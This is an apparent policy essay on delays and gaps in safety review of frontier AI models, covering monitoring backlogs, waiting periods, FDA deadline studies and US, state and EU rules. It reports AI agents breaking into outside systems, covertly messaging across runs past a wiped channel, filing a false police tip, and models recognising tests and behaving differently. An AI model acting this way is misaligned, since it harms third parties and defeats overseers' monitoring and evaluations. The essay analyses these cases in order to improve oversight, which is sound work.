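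Human review could probably speed up a great deal. People read 50 transcripts in an ordinary week, but they might be able to read more. At 15 minutes each, 5,000 flags would take 1,250 hours, so 31 people could finish them in a week. A company of Anthropic's size could find 31 engineers, although not all of them would know what to look for. Many of the flags might also have the same cause, and removing it would resolve them together. Anthropic's monitors raise so many flags in a normal week that 5,000 is only 5% of the total, and software usually filters out most of them. The queue would reach 100 weeks only if the software could not filter out most of the extra flags.

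Anthropic has already widened one search quickly. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins in July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. By September the search had covered about 481 million transcripts, as Stan reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). No human team could have read that many, so software must have done nearly all of the work. But these events were already over, and in a live incident even a week of reading could be too long.

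### Signs that took months to understand

The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search lasted from May to July 2026. Agents in OpenAI's internal training and hacking evaluations exchanged messages between runs that the company had meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wiped the message board that the agents were using, but they built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Engineers saw some of the traffic in May but did not understand it until the July audit.

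The three delays don't describe this case very well. OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026). People noticed some of it but did not realise how serious it was. A report on how promptly OpenAI's staff handled flags could have shown excellent results throughout, because the monitoring never raised the most important ones. Extra reviewers would have helped only if their job included connecting events from different runs. That is harder than judging one transcript at a time, since each transcript might contain only one side of an exchange.

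OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test in which the agents broke into Hugging Face. There is good reason to do this, because a model that refuses to hack can't show testers how well it hacks, but the test then needs stronger containment than ordinary use would. Anthropic's models also ran without the monitoring that the company uses on public versions when they broke into real companies' systems. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that missing safeguards and too little testing may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not say which ones.

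Anthropic was slow to recognise a smaller incident of its own. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". On 9 October, Anthropic published an account of this and other unintended actions by Claude on real websites. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

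Anthropic had been selling Haiku 4.5 since 2025, so a gate on public release could not have affected what the model did inside the company in July 2026. A stricter gate on new models would not have helped either. Anthropic lacked a timely check on what its agents had already sent outside the company.

### A minimum wait before internal use

A developer could apply the idea of a software cooldown to new models, keeping each one out of ordinary work for a fixed time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a legal minimum that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. annawang argues that the minimum would probably have to rise because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in very long tasks or in large groups of agents.

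During training, a developer saves successive versions of a model, known as checkpoints. Under the proposal, it would send an independent auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. The waiting period would then begin, and until it ended the developer could use the checkpoint only for safety testing and further training. The hash would show whether the version staff later used was the one that had been tested.

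The rule would cover a family of models only once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could approve early use of a single checkpoint, for example if the developer had just trained a model that could counter one already causing damage. annawang would let developers keep training the next checkpoint during the wait. A training ban would give them a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and their research methods would keep improving in the meantime, so the next model might be a bigger jump in capability.

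In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, suggests a narrower rule that would bar developers, for an initial 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic has promised to try this for 14 days with each model that advances the frontier. The promise covers only capabilities research, so employees could use the new model for other work from the first day, which annawang's rule would forbid.

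Ten calendar days contain about seven working days, and 14 contain ten. Charnock and colleagues expect testers with that little time to find only obvious weaknesses. Sixty calendar days contain about 43 working days, more than twice the 20 working days in the European code of practice.

Critics of the 14-day promise mostly object that it would barely slow AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that waiting 14 days for each of six more model generations would add only 84 days. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that even a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months. The effect is small because researchers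 would keep working with the last approved model, which is only slightly worse.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more favourable but also wants a longer wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days by about two weeks. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses how uncertain they are.

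These calculations treat the wait as a way of slowing the whole field. If the aim is to give reviewers time, a small effect on the pace of research is an advantage, because a company is more likely to accept a rule that lets its staff keep working with a nearly equal model. Two other objections are more serious for review. Safety testing would be exempt from the wait, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Extra time is also of limited use if the tests don't work, and Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

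A long wait could also create a queue. At OpenAI's autumn pace of one new or updated set of models every 19 days, a 60-day wait for each would usually have kept three sets waiting at once, and OpenAI would have needed about three times as many testers as for one set. annawang's rule avoids some of this by exempting models that are no more capable than the last one. But a model can behave worse without being more capable, and the exemption would let that model go into use without a wait.

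### Using only released models for AI research

Brinton proposes a simpler rule, under which laboratories could use only publicly released models for their internal research. Outsiders could then examine the same models that were speeding up AI development. Brinton argues that this would make the race between companies less secretive and less intense without much harm to their revenue, but concedes that the rule would not slow development enough by itself.

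The rule would give developers a strong reason to release models sooner. Under it, Anthropic would have had to choose in April between offering Mythos Preview to everyone, including people who wanted to misuse its hacking ability, and not using the model in its own research. A developer in that position might well decide that the model was safe enough to release.

The proposal also assumes that the public and the laboratory face the same dangers. A model that strangers could use to attack computers may be fairly safe with a small, trusted team, while a model that is harmless in a chat window could do serious damage with access to the systems that train its successor. Public release is weak evidence about the danger inside the laboratory, because few customers give a model anything like the access it has there.

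Brinton's rule would also need a definition of a released model. If Anthropic's researchers could use Fable 5 without the safeguards on the public version, they would still be using a model that the public had never been able to examine.

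## What the law does when a review is not finished in time

A compulsory minimum wait, like the one annawang proposes for new models, would need a law. Lawmakers who require safety reviews also have to decide whether a product can be released when its review is late or must wait until the review is finished.

Under US drug law, a company that wants to test a new drug on people may start 30 days after applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if the review is unfinished, unless the agency orders it to hold off. To sell the drug, the company has to wait for approval, however long that takes. The difference makes sense because a trial involves a limited number of volunteers and doctors can stop it, whereas an approved drug may reach millions of people.

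### Deadlines, minimum waits and duties to publish

A review deadline requires an agency to decide by a certain date. A minimum wait bars the developer from releasing the product before a set date, even if nobody is examining it. A duty to publish requires the developer to disclose its safety rules or test results, but usually lets the developer choose the release date.

Suppose testers need 45 days to examine a model and the law gives them 30. If the model can't be released without their approval, the release waits another 15 days. If the developer can release it once the deadline passes, users can get it with a third of the testing still to do. A 30-day minimum wait has the same result, unless somebody has the power to extend it. Under a duty to publish, the developer can release the model on the first day, as long as it publishes the required documents.

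### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. By 2008 it had promised to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. A drug did not go on sale just because the agency missed its target date.

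The deadlines still put pressure on reviewers. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that politicians can see a late decision at once and can punish it by cutting the agency's funds, while a poor decision may take years to come to light, if it ever does. An agency that wants to keep its staff therefore has a reason to decide on time even when its reviewers want more information.

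The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the fees and deadlines to 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Patients who needed those drugs got them sooner, so any loss of safety has to be weighed against that benefit.

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues published the best-known evidence of such a loss in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline with other approved drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest label warning. In their first results, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline had such problems, compared with 3% of the others.

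The FDA found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings but said some were also missing from the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The correction lowered the ratio of the two rates from almost five to three. Only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had severe problems, so four or five missing warnings made a real difference to the ratio.

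Hard cases could also explain some of the gap. Reviewers take longer over drugs with worrying trial results, so these drugs may be more likely to reach the deadline. They may also be more likely to cause problems later, even if the reviewers did nothing wrong.

The 2012 paper extended the work and again found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the last stage of review, when reviewers should be working out what warnings a drug needs, suffered most. Clark Nardinelli, the FDA economist who had criticised the 2008 study, responded with Schick and Lanthier in *Time Enough for Safety*, which argues that the 2012 paper left out obvious confounding factors and contained errors. When they cleaned the data and added those factors, the link between deadline approvals and safety problems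 was no longer statistically significant.

Other researchers have since found similar patterns. In a 2017 study, Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years (abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*). After adjusting for other factors, they found that drugs approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. The 95% confidence interval was 1.19 to 3.05, so the true effect could be anywhere from modest to very large.

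Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, and that drugs approved in those surges are associated with more hospitalizations and deaths. These dates have no bearing on how hard a drug is to assess, so the pattern is harder to attribute to difficult drugs, although regulators could be choosing which drugs to clear before a holiday.

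Together, these studies make it likely that deadlines reduce safety somewhat, though the size of the effect is disputed. As with the hurried patent examiners, the pressure seems to have this effect without anyone lowering the official standard. So if reviewers face consequences for finishing late, keeping a product off the market until its review is done is not enough to protect the quality of that review.

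One remedy is to treat rushed approvals as provisional. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a Cato Institute research brief on the same work, suggests a "holding tank", in which regulators would re-examine some of the drugs they approved in busy periods before making the approvals final. It also suggests spreading approvals more evenly over the year.

### Thirty days of access under the US order

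The main federal rule for frontier models in the United States is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It sets a voluntary 30-day window for government access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the draft would make American companies less competitive.

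Thirty calendar days is the maximum, so a developer could offer testers only three days. A developer who offers the full period gives them about 21 working days, just over the 20 that the European code of practice treats as enough for most evaluations.

The window also closes earlier than many summaries of the order suggest. It ends when the model goes to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, rather than at public release. If Anthropic had followed this procedure with Mythos Preview, the government's review period would have come before the April release to selected organisations, which was about three months before a model of the same class went on general sale. Government testers could finish late work during the partner stage if the developer let them, but the order doesn't entitle them to.

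Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A model that hacks poorly could fall outside the definition even if it gives expert help with biological weapons or misreports its own actions. CAISI's separate voluntary agreements do include biology.

If the 30 days end before the testers have finished, the developer can go ahead, because the order doesn't require government clearance.

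### A framework that nobody outside can read

The framework drawn up under the order was still secret when *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced that the campaign group Protect Democracy was suing to obtain the text. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in the autumn, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had then declined to hand over key documents.

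Conner's description of the framework as licensing in practice is plausible. A company that sells to the government, or needs its goodwill over chips and export rules, may not feel free to refuse a test or an official's request for more time. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how extensive a system it sets up for review before release. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses the ordinary rulemaking process.

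Whether this amounts to licensing depends on what happens when officials and a developer disagree, and no public case has tested that. If it is licensing, it lacks the features that make licensing tolerable. An applicant for an ordinary licence can read the conditions, knows roughly when to expect an answer and can appeal against a refusal. Under the order, even what happens when the review period ends is uncertain. A developer may release a model after 30 days, but an official could perhaps persuade it to wait for 60, and the public would not learn about it.

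Large developers at least know what the framework contains. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wants the text published. Leaving those developers out is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once its weights are published, so a check before release matters more for open models than for others.

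### OpenAI's plan for a late tester

OpenAI proposed a stricter federal law in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day President Trump signed the order. Under the proposal, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

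The law would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or anything else, developers could "deploy without penalty".

Khan (2026) reviews the proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan argues that this requirement would be weakest when the tester was busiest, and would bind developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

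How many reviews CAISI finished in time would depend heavily on staffing, by a rough calculation. Khan counts about five frontier developers. If each matched OpenAI's autumn pace of one new or updated set of models every 19 days, together they would release about 96 sets a year. A team that spent four weeks on each set could finish 13 a year, so CAISI would need eight teams. With four teams, it would finish 52, and developers would legally release the other 44 without a completed evaluation. A Congress that wanted to weaken the requirement could do so without changing the law, by leaving CAISI's budget alone while the number of models grew.

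OpenAI's answer is to let minor updates skip the evaluation. If half of the 96 sets qualified, four teams could handle the remaining 48. But the teams would be busy 92% of the time, and waits rise steeply when reviewers have so little spare time. Some evaluations would still miss the deadline whenever several companies released models in the same month.

The default would affect the quality of finished reviews too. A tester who knows that the model will be released on day 30 regardless has good reason to deliver a thin report on day 29, since the alternative is no report. Developers could also gain by delaying access, unless the review period started only when the testers had everything they needed.

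There is a decent case for OpenAI's approach, because without a time limit an underfunded agency could keep a safe and useful model off the market for months, and a hostile government could do so on purpose. OpenAI also wants Congress to build up CAISI's staff, computers and legal powers before the evaluations become compulsory. Khan accepts the value of not placing a single government censor between a company and the public, but points out that disclosure and lawsuits can't undo a catastrophe.

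Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it misses the deadline. This would work well for a temporary surge, such as three launches in one week, because the testers could catch up afterwards. It would not help much if CAISI were permanently too small, because the backlog would keep growing and the extensions would run out as the original deadlines had.

Money would help more. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to Khan, who expects hiring to be the main difficulty because AI companies can pay experts far more. The FDA received money to help it meet its review deadlines. Drug companies' fees paid for about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on reviewing new drugs in 2008.

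A tester with enough staff could still lack independence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at a government AI centre called CAISSI, apparently CAISI under a new name, had begun answering informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. If that office could influence when a test ended or what its report contained, hiring more staff would not solve the problem.

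### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would allow models to be released by default, but the government could stop them. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from the Office of Representative Trahan, anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report on its abilities and risks no later than its release. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an outside verifier licensed by the Commerce Department.

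The verifier would have continuous access to the company's unredacted records and would judge whether its precautions were good enough. The summary mentions no requirement to delay a release until the verifier has made that judgement. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

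The secretary could then suspend the model. A provisional order would require only a preliminary judgement and expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Both kinds could restrict development and internal use as well as release, so the government could act on a danger inside the company that restrictions on public release alone would not address.

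These time limits apply to the government. If officials had not made their case after 45 days, the restriction would lapse and the company could carry on. Forty-five days is about 32 working days, which is longer than most outside testers get now, and a provisional order followed immediately by a final one would give officials 135 days. But the first order would require evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and an overloaded verifier who had not finished the review would have none. For an unexamined model, the bill would therefore have the same result as OpenAI's proposal.

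Private verifiers could expand with demand because the developers would pay them. That creates a conflict of interest, which the bill would require a congressional watchdog to report on every year. Khan, commenting on a similar idea in OpenAI's proposal, doubts that enough qualified assessors exist. Khan thinks government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent, since there are only about five developers to examine.

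### Amodei's call for a power to block

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for rules like those for aircraft. Models above a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Either a public agency or licensed private organisations could do the testing. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks.

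Amodei's essay leaves unclear whether a model could be released before its testing is finished. The comparison with aircraft suggests it could not, since an aircraft can't carry passengers until it has passed its tests. But he ties the power to block a release to the assessment's findings, and an unfinished assessment has none yet. He also sets no time limit for the testing. A law based on his essay would have to specify whether a developer must pass the assessment before release or only avoid failing it. A shortage of testers would delay models under the first rule but allow them to be released untested under the second.

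In the same essay, Amodei warns that AI will overload the drug approval system with new medicines unless regulators change how they work. He doesn't discuss whether frequent releases could overload his proposed model tests in the same way, and his own company's models would be among those waiting to be tested.

### What states and the European Union require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models that rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks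 and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

None of the three requires a developer to get outside approval before a release. A yearly audit might examine a developer's procedures months after a model's release. Developers can easily publish required reports on time because they write the reports and choose the release dates, but the reports can still contain errors. OpenAI published a safety card with GPT-6 Astra and corrected some of the card's test scores 19 days later.

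The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to assess a model's most serious risks before putting it on the European market, and to release it only if they judge those risks acceptable. They also promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a report by the time of release. If the full report isn't ready, a company acting in good faith can submit an interim one and take up to 15 more business days to finish, while the model is already on sale. The Commission doesn't approve models before release, but it can later require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. Under the Act's timetable, its power to impose fines began in August 2026.

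| Rule | What must happen before release | If outside review is late | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory; up to 30 days of government access | Model can go out | In force, with no published framework as of the autumn |
| OpenAI's proposal | Government evaluation | Model can go out | Proposal |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer's report, at the latest on release | Model can go out | Bill |
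| Amodei's proposal | Outside testing | Not settled | Proposal |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer's own risk assessment and at least an interim report | Model can go out | In force |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and model report | No outside review required | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework | No outside review required | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework | Model can go out; audits are annual | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

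The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its sponsors are specifically targeting these three state laws. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the next Congress opens on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would also give officials 180 days to write the minimum standards for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers. They could easily miss that deadline. Khan notes that a 2022 law requires companies to report serious cyber incidents, and that four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents count. If the state laws stopped applying as soon as the federal one passed, and the federal rules then took four years, developers would have fewer obligations in effect during that time than they have now. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until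 the federal rules are ready.

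## Do the software remedies carry over to frontier AI?

Gates, waiting periods and blocked defaults all have a record in software, and several plans for AI models resemble them. The case for borrowing them is an argument by analogy:

1. These remedies reduced the harm from software that developers released faster than anyone could check it.
2. They worked where faults showed soon, someone other than the protected user found them, somebody could withdraw the release, the channel refused items by default, and the product behaved the same way in tests as in use.
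3. Frontier models meet the same conditions.
4. The same remedies would therefore reduce the harm from frontier models that developers release faster than anyone can check them.

Santos-Grueiro's reconstruction of past attacks is good evidence that cooldowns would have reduced harm on npm. The evidence is weaker for Apple's and Google's gates, because neither company publishes much about the harmful items its reviewers stop.

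None of the remedies needed all five conditions. A cooldown requires someone else to find the fault quickly and the registry to withdraw the release, but it can work in a channel that admits everything by default. A gate requires the channel to refuse releases by default and the product to behave under test as it does in normal use. If the gate catches the fault, there is no release to withdraw. So if a frontier model fails one condition, that may rule out only some of the remedies.

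Whether frontier models meet the conditions depends on how the developer makes them available. Most customers use a served model, which runs on the developer's computers and answers requests over the internet. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Other models stay inside the company.

### How soon faults show and who finds them

A one-week wait would help with faults in served models that come to light within days, but it would do little about those that take months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and, Asia Times reports, suspended it three days later under a US government order. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way past the model's safeguards. By contrast, OpenAI's engineers saw signs of their agents' break-ins in May but did not understand them until July. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*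 (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours appear only after deployment, when users and surroundings change in ways testers did not foresee.

Security companies examine new npm packages within minutes, but academic research on AI is much slower. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models, mostly in fields such as medicine, law and coding. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on Epoch AI's capability index. That is more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year. The gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that stated when the tests took place, so estimating dates for the other papers may have inflated the main figure. Even so, a developer that relies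 on published research to expose a new model's faults will often have replaced the model before the research appears.

Specialist evaluators are faster. SecureBio reported a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI gave it early access and SecureBio already had a test ready. A waiting period for AI models would depend on a few teams like this one, and on developers giving them early access.

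Cooldowns on npm also protect the people who choose to wait. A customer who waits a month to use a new AI agent protects its own systems too, but the agent can still harm people who never use it, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face. Those third parties are safer only if everybody waits, which means the developer has to hold the model back.

When a model stays inside the company, no customers can notice its faults, so only employees and any evaluators the company admits can find them. When the weights are published, any researcher can examine the model directly. But some faults may appear only after release, because someone can remove the model's safeguards and share the altered copy with people who could not have made it themselves. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that customisation for harmless purposes can weaken safeguards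 by accident. Reviewers of published weights therefore have to consider how other people could change the model.

### Withdrawing a model

The suspension of Fable 5 shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a model it serves. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company disabled both models for every customer. In a 30 June post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day.

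Withdrawal was fast and reversible, as it is when Chrome disables an extension, and it carried the same risk of a wrong decision. Anthropic objected that officials had acted on a narrow finding that exposed only minor, known flaws, and that the same standard would stop all new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that view, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders had little information for judging the dispute.

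Nobody can do the same with published weights. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required safety test. By then several people had downloaded it and posted copies elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removing a model from hosting sites can deter many casual misusers, but that determined people can still find a copy.

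Removal works better on npm partly because most users cooperate. A programmer who has installed a harmful version of axios wants to get rid of it, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it wants to keep it. Developers can't force users to install a safer version either.

Reviewers therefore have to do before weights are published what they could otherwise do after release. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits on dangerous abilities for models with published weights than for served models, and releasing riskier models in stages. Their example is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, a wider group then got access to a served version, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so this is a developer's account of its own conduct, but the sequence is sensible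 because the served stages can expose faults while Z.AI can still switch the model off.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, but it fails if a user supplies the missing information.

Models with published weights also usually trail the best models that companies run on their own servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released in February, put the gap at less than a year and narrowing. The lag gives reviewers some months of experience with similar abilities before they appear in a model that nobody can withdraw.

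A company can switch off an internal model at least as easily as one it serves to users, but any code, data and tests the internal model has produced will still be in use.

### Who can refuse a release

Apple and GitHub stand between developers and users, so either can change the default for everyone at once. No comparable body stands between OpenAI and its customers. OpenAI builds the model, judges the tests and decides on the release, and current American law lets it go ahead if outside reviewers are late. Refusal was the default for GPT-6.1 Astra only because OpenAI chose to apply its own standard, and the same is true of internal use.

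Hosting sites such as Hugging Face are the closest equivalent to npm for models with published weights. A site could hold each new frontier model until someone had examined it. But the developer could post the weights elsewhere, and people would probably follow a popular model to another site more readily than they would an obscure JavaScript package.

### Models that recognise tests

The owner of a browser extension can plan for it to turn harmful after approval, but an AI model that can tell tests from real use might behave better in tests without anyone having planned it.

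Many models can tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The weakest models' scores were equivalent to picking out the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, 76% of the time. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 89%, and guessing would score 50%. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best, and developers have since released stronger ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that all of them distinguished test prompts from real ones.

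A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, or act on it. The evidence on whether this awareness affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) surveys earlier experiments that strengthened or weakened it. Some changed the models' behaviour, by amounts and in directions that varied between models, while another found at most small effects. Li and colleagues point out that a model might also behave worse in a test if it concludes that its actions there have no consequences.

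Reviewers have already lost some evidence because models recognized that they were being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for a similar reason.

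Testing becomes less efficient when a model recognises some of the tests. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in one in 100 real tasks. Testers who run 500 realistic tasks have less than a 1% chance of missing this. If the model recognises four in five tests and behaves well in those, the chance rises to 37%, and testers need 2,500 tasks to be as sure as before. They could run the extra tests if they had more time. But if the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, no number of tests will expose the fault, and reviewers have to monitor the model's real work or examine its internal activity instead.

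| Condition | Served model | Published weights | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults show soon | Some in days, others in months | The same, plus faults that other people add later | Some in minutes, others in months |
| Someone else finds them | Outside testers and customers | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Mostly employees |
| Somebody can withdraw it | Yes, within hours | No | Yes, but its work remains |
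| Refusal is the default | Only if the developer chooses | Only if the developer chooses | Only if the developer chooses |
| Same behaviour under test | Uncertain | Uncertain, but outsiders can examine the model | Uncertain, but staff can monitor real work |

Frontier models therefore meet the conditions only in part. Fast withdrawal works well for models that developers host but not at all for published weights, so review before release is much more valuable for weights. But that review depends on tests, which are less trustworthy for a model than for most software.

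### Advantages that app reviewers lack

AI reviewers have an easier job in other ways, since they would have far fewer releases to check. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that when Elon Musk called in September for developers to test one another's models, he named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Even if eight companies each matched OpenAI's autumn pace of one new or updated set of models every 19 days, they would release about 154 sets a year. Apple's App Store receives that many submissions in about four minutes, based on the 378,000 a week that Apple reported in October 2026.

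Each release can also get far more attention. Anthropic says its staff, two governments' testers and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards before launch. By comparison, a US patent examiner gets nineteen hours per application. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's next release, mentions a safety document of more than 200 pages and describes such documents as "now frequent". These documents are a sign of effort, but people outside the company still have to read them all.

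Money should not be the obstacle. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Those commitments stretch over several years, but 0.1% of that sum would be about $517 million, five times the yearly budget that a draft House bill implies for CAISI.

The developer of a served model can also see how people use it. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. GitHub can't see what a package does after someone installs it.

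These advantages have a limit. A single frontier model may reach hundreds of millions of people within days, so its reviewers need to be right far more often than those at a software store, which can let some harmful apps through without a catastrophe. Model reviewers can hire staff and buy computing power, but some tests take weeks to design and run.

### Can one company slow down alone?

Programmers who adopt a cooldown protect themselves by waiting, but an AI company that waits takes most of the losses, in customers and competitive position, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Even on npm, where waiting was in people's own interest, few projects chose it until GitHub changed the default, and AI companies have much less reason to volunteer.

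In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, calls this "a giant collective action problem".

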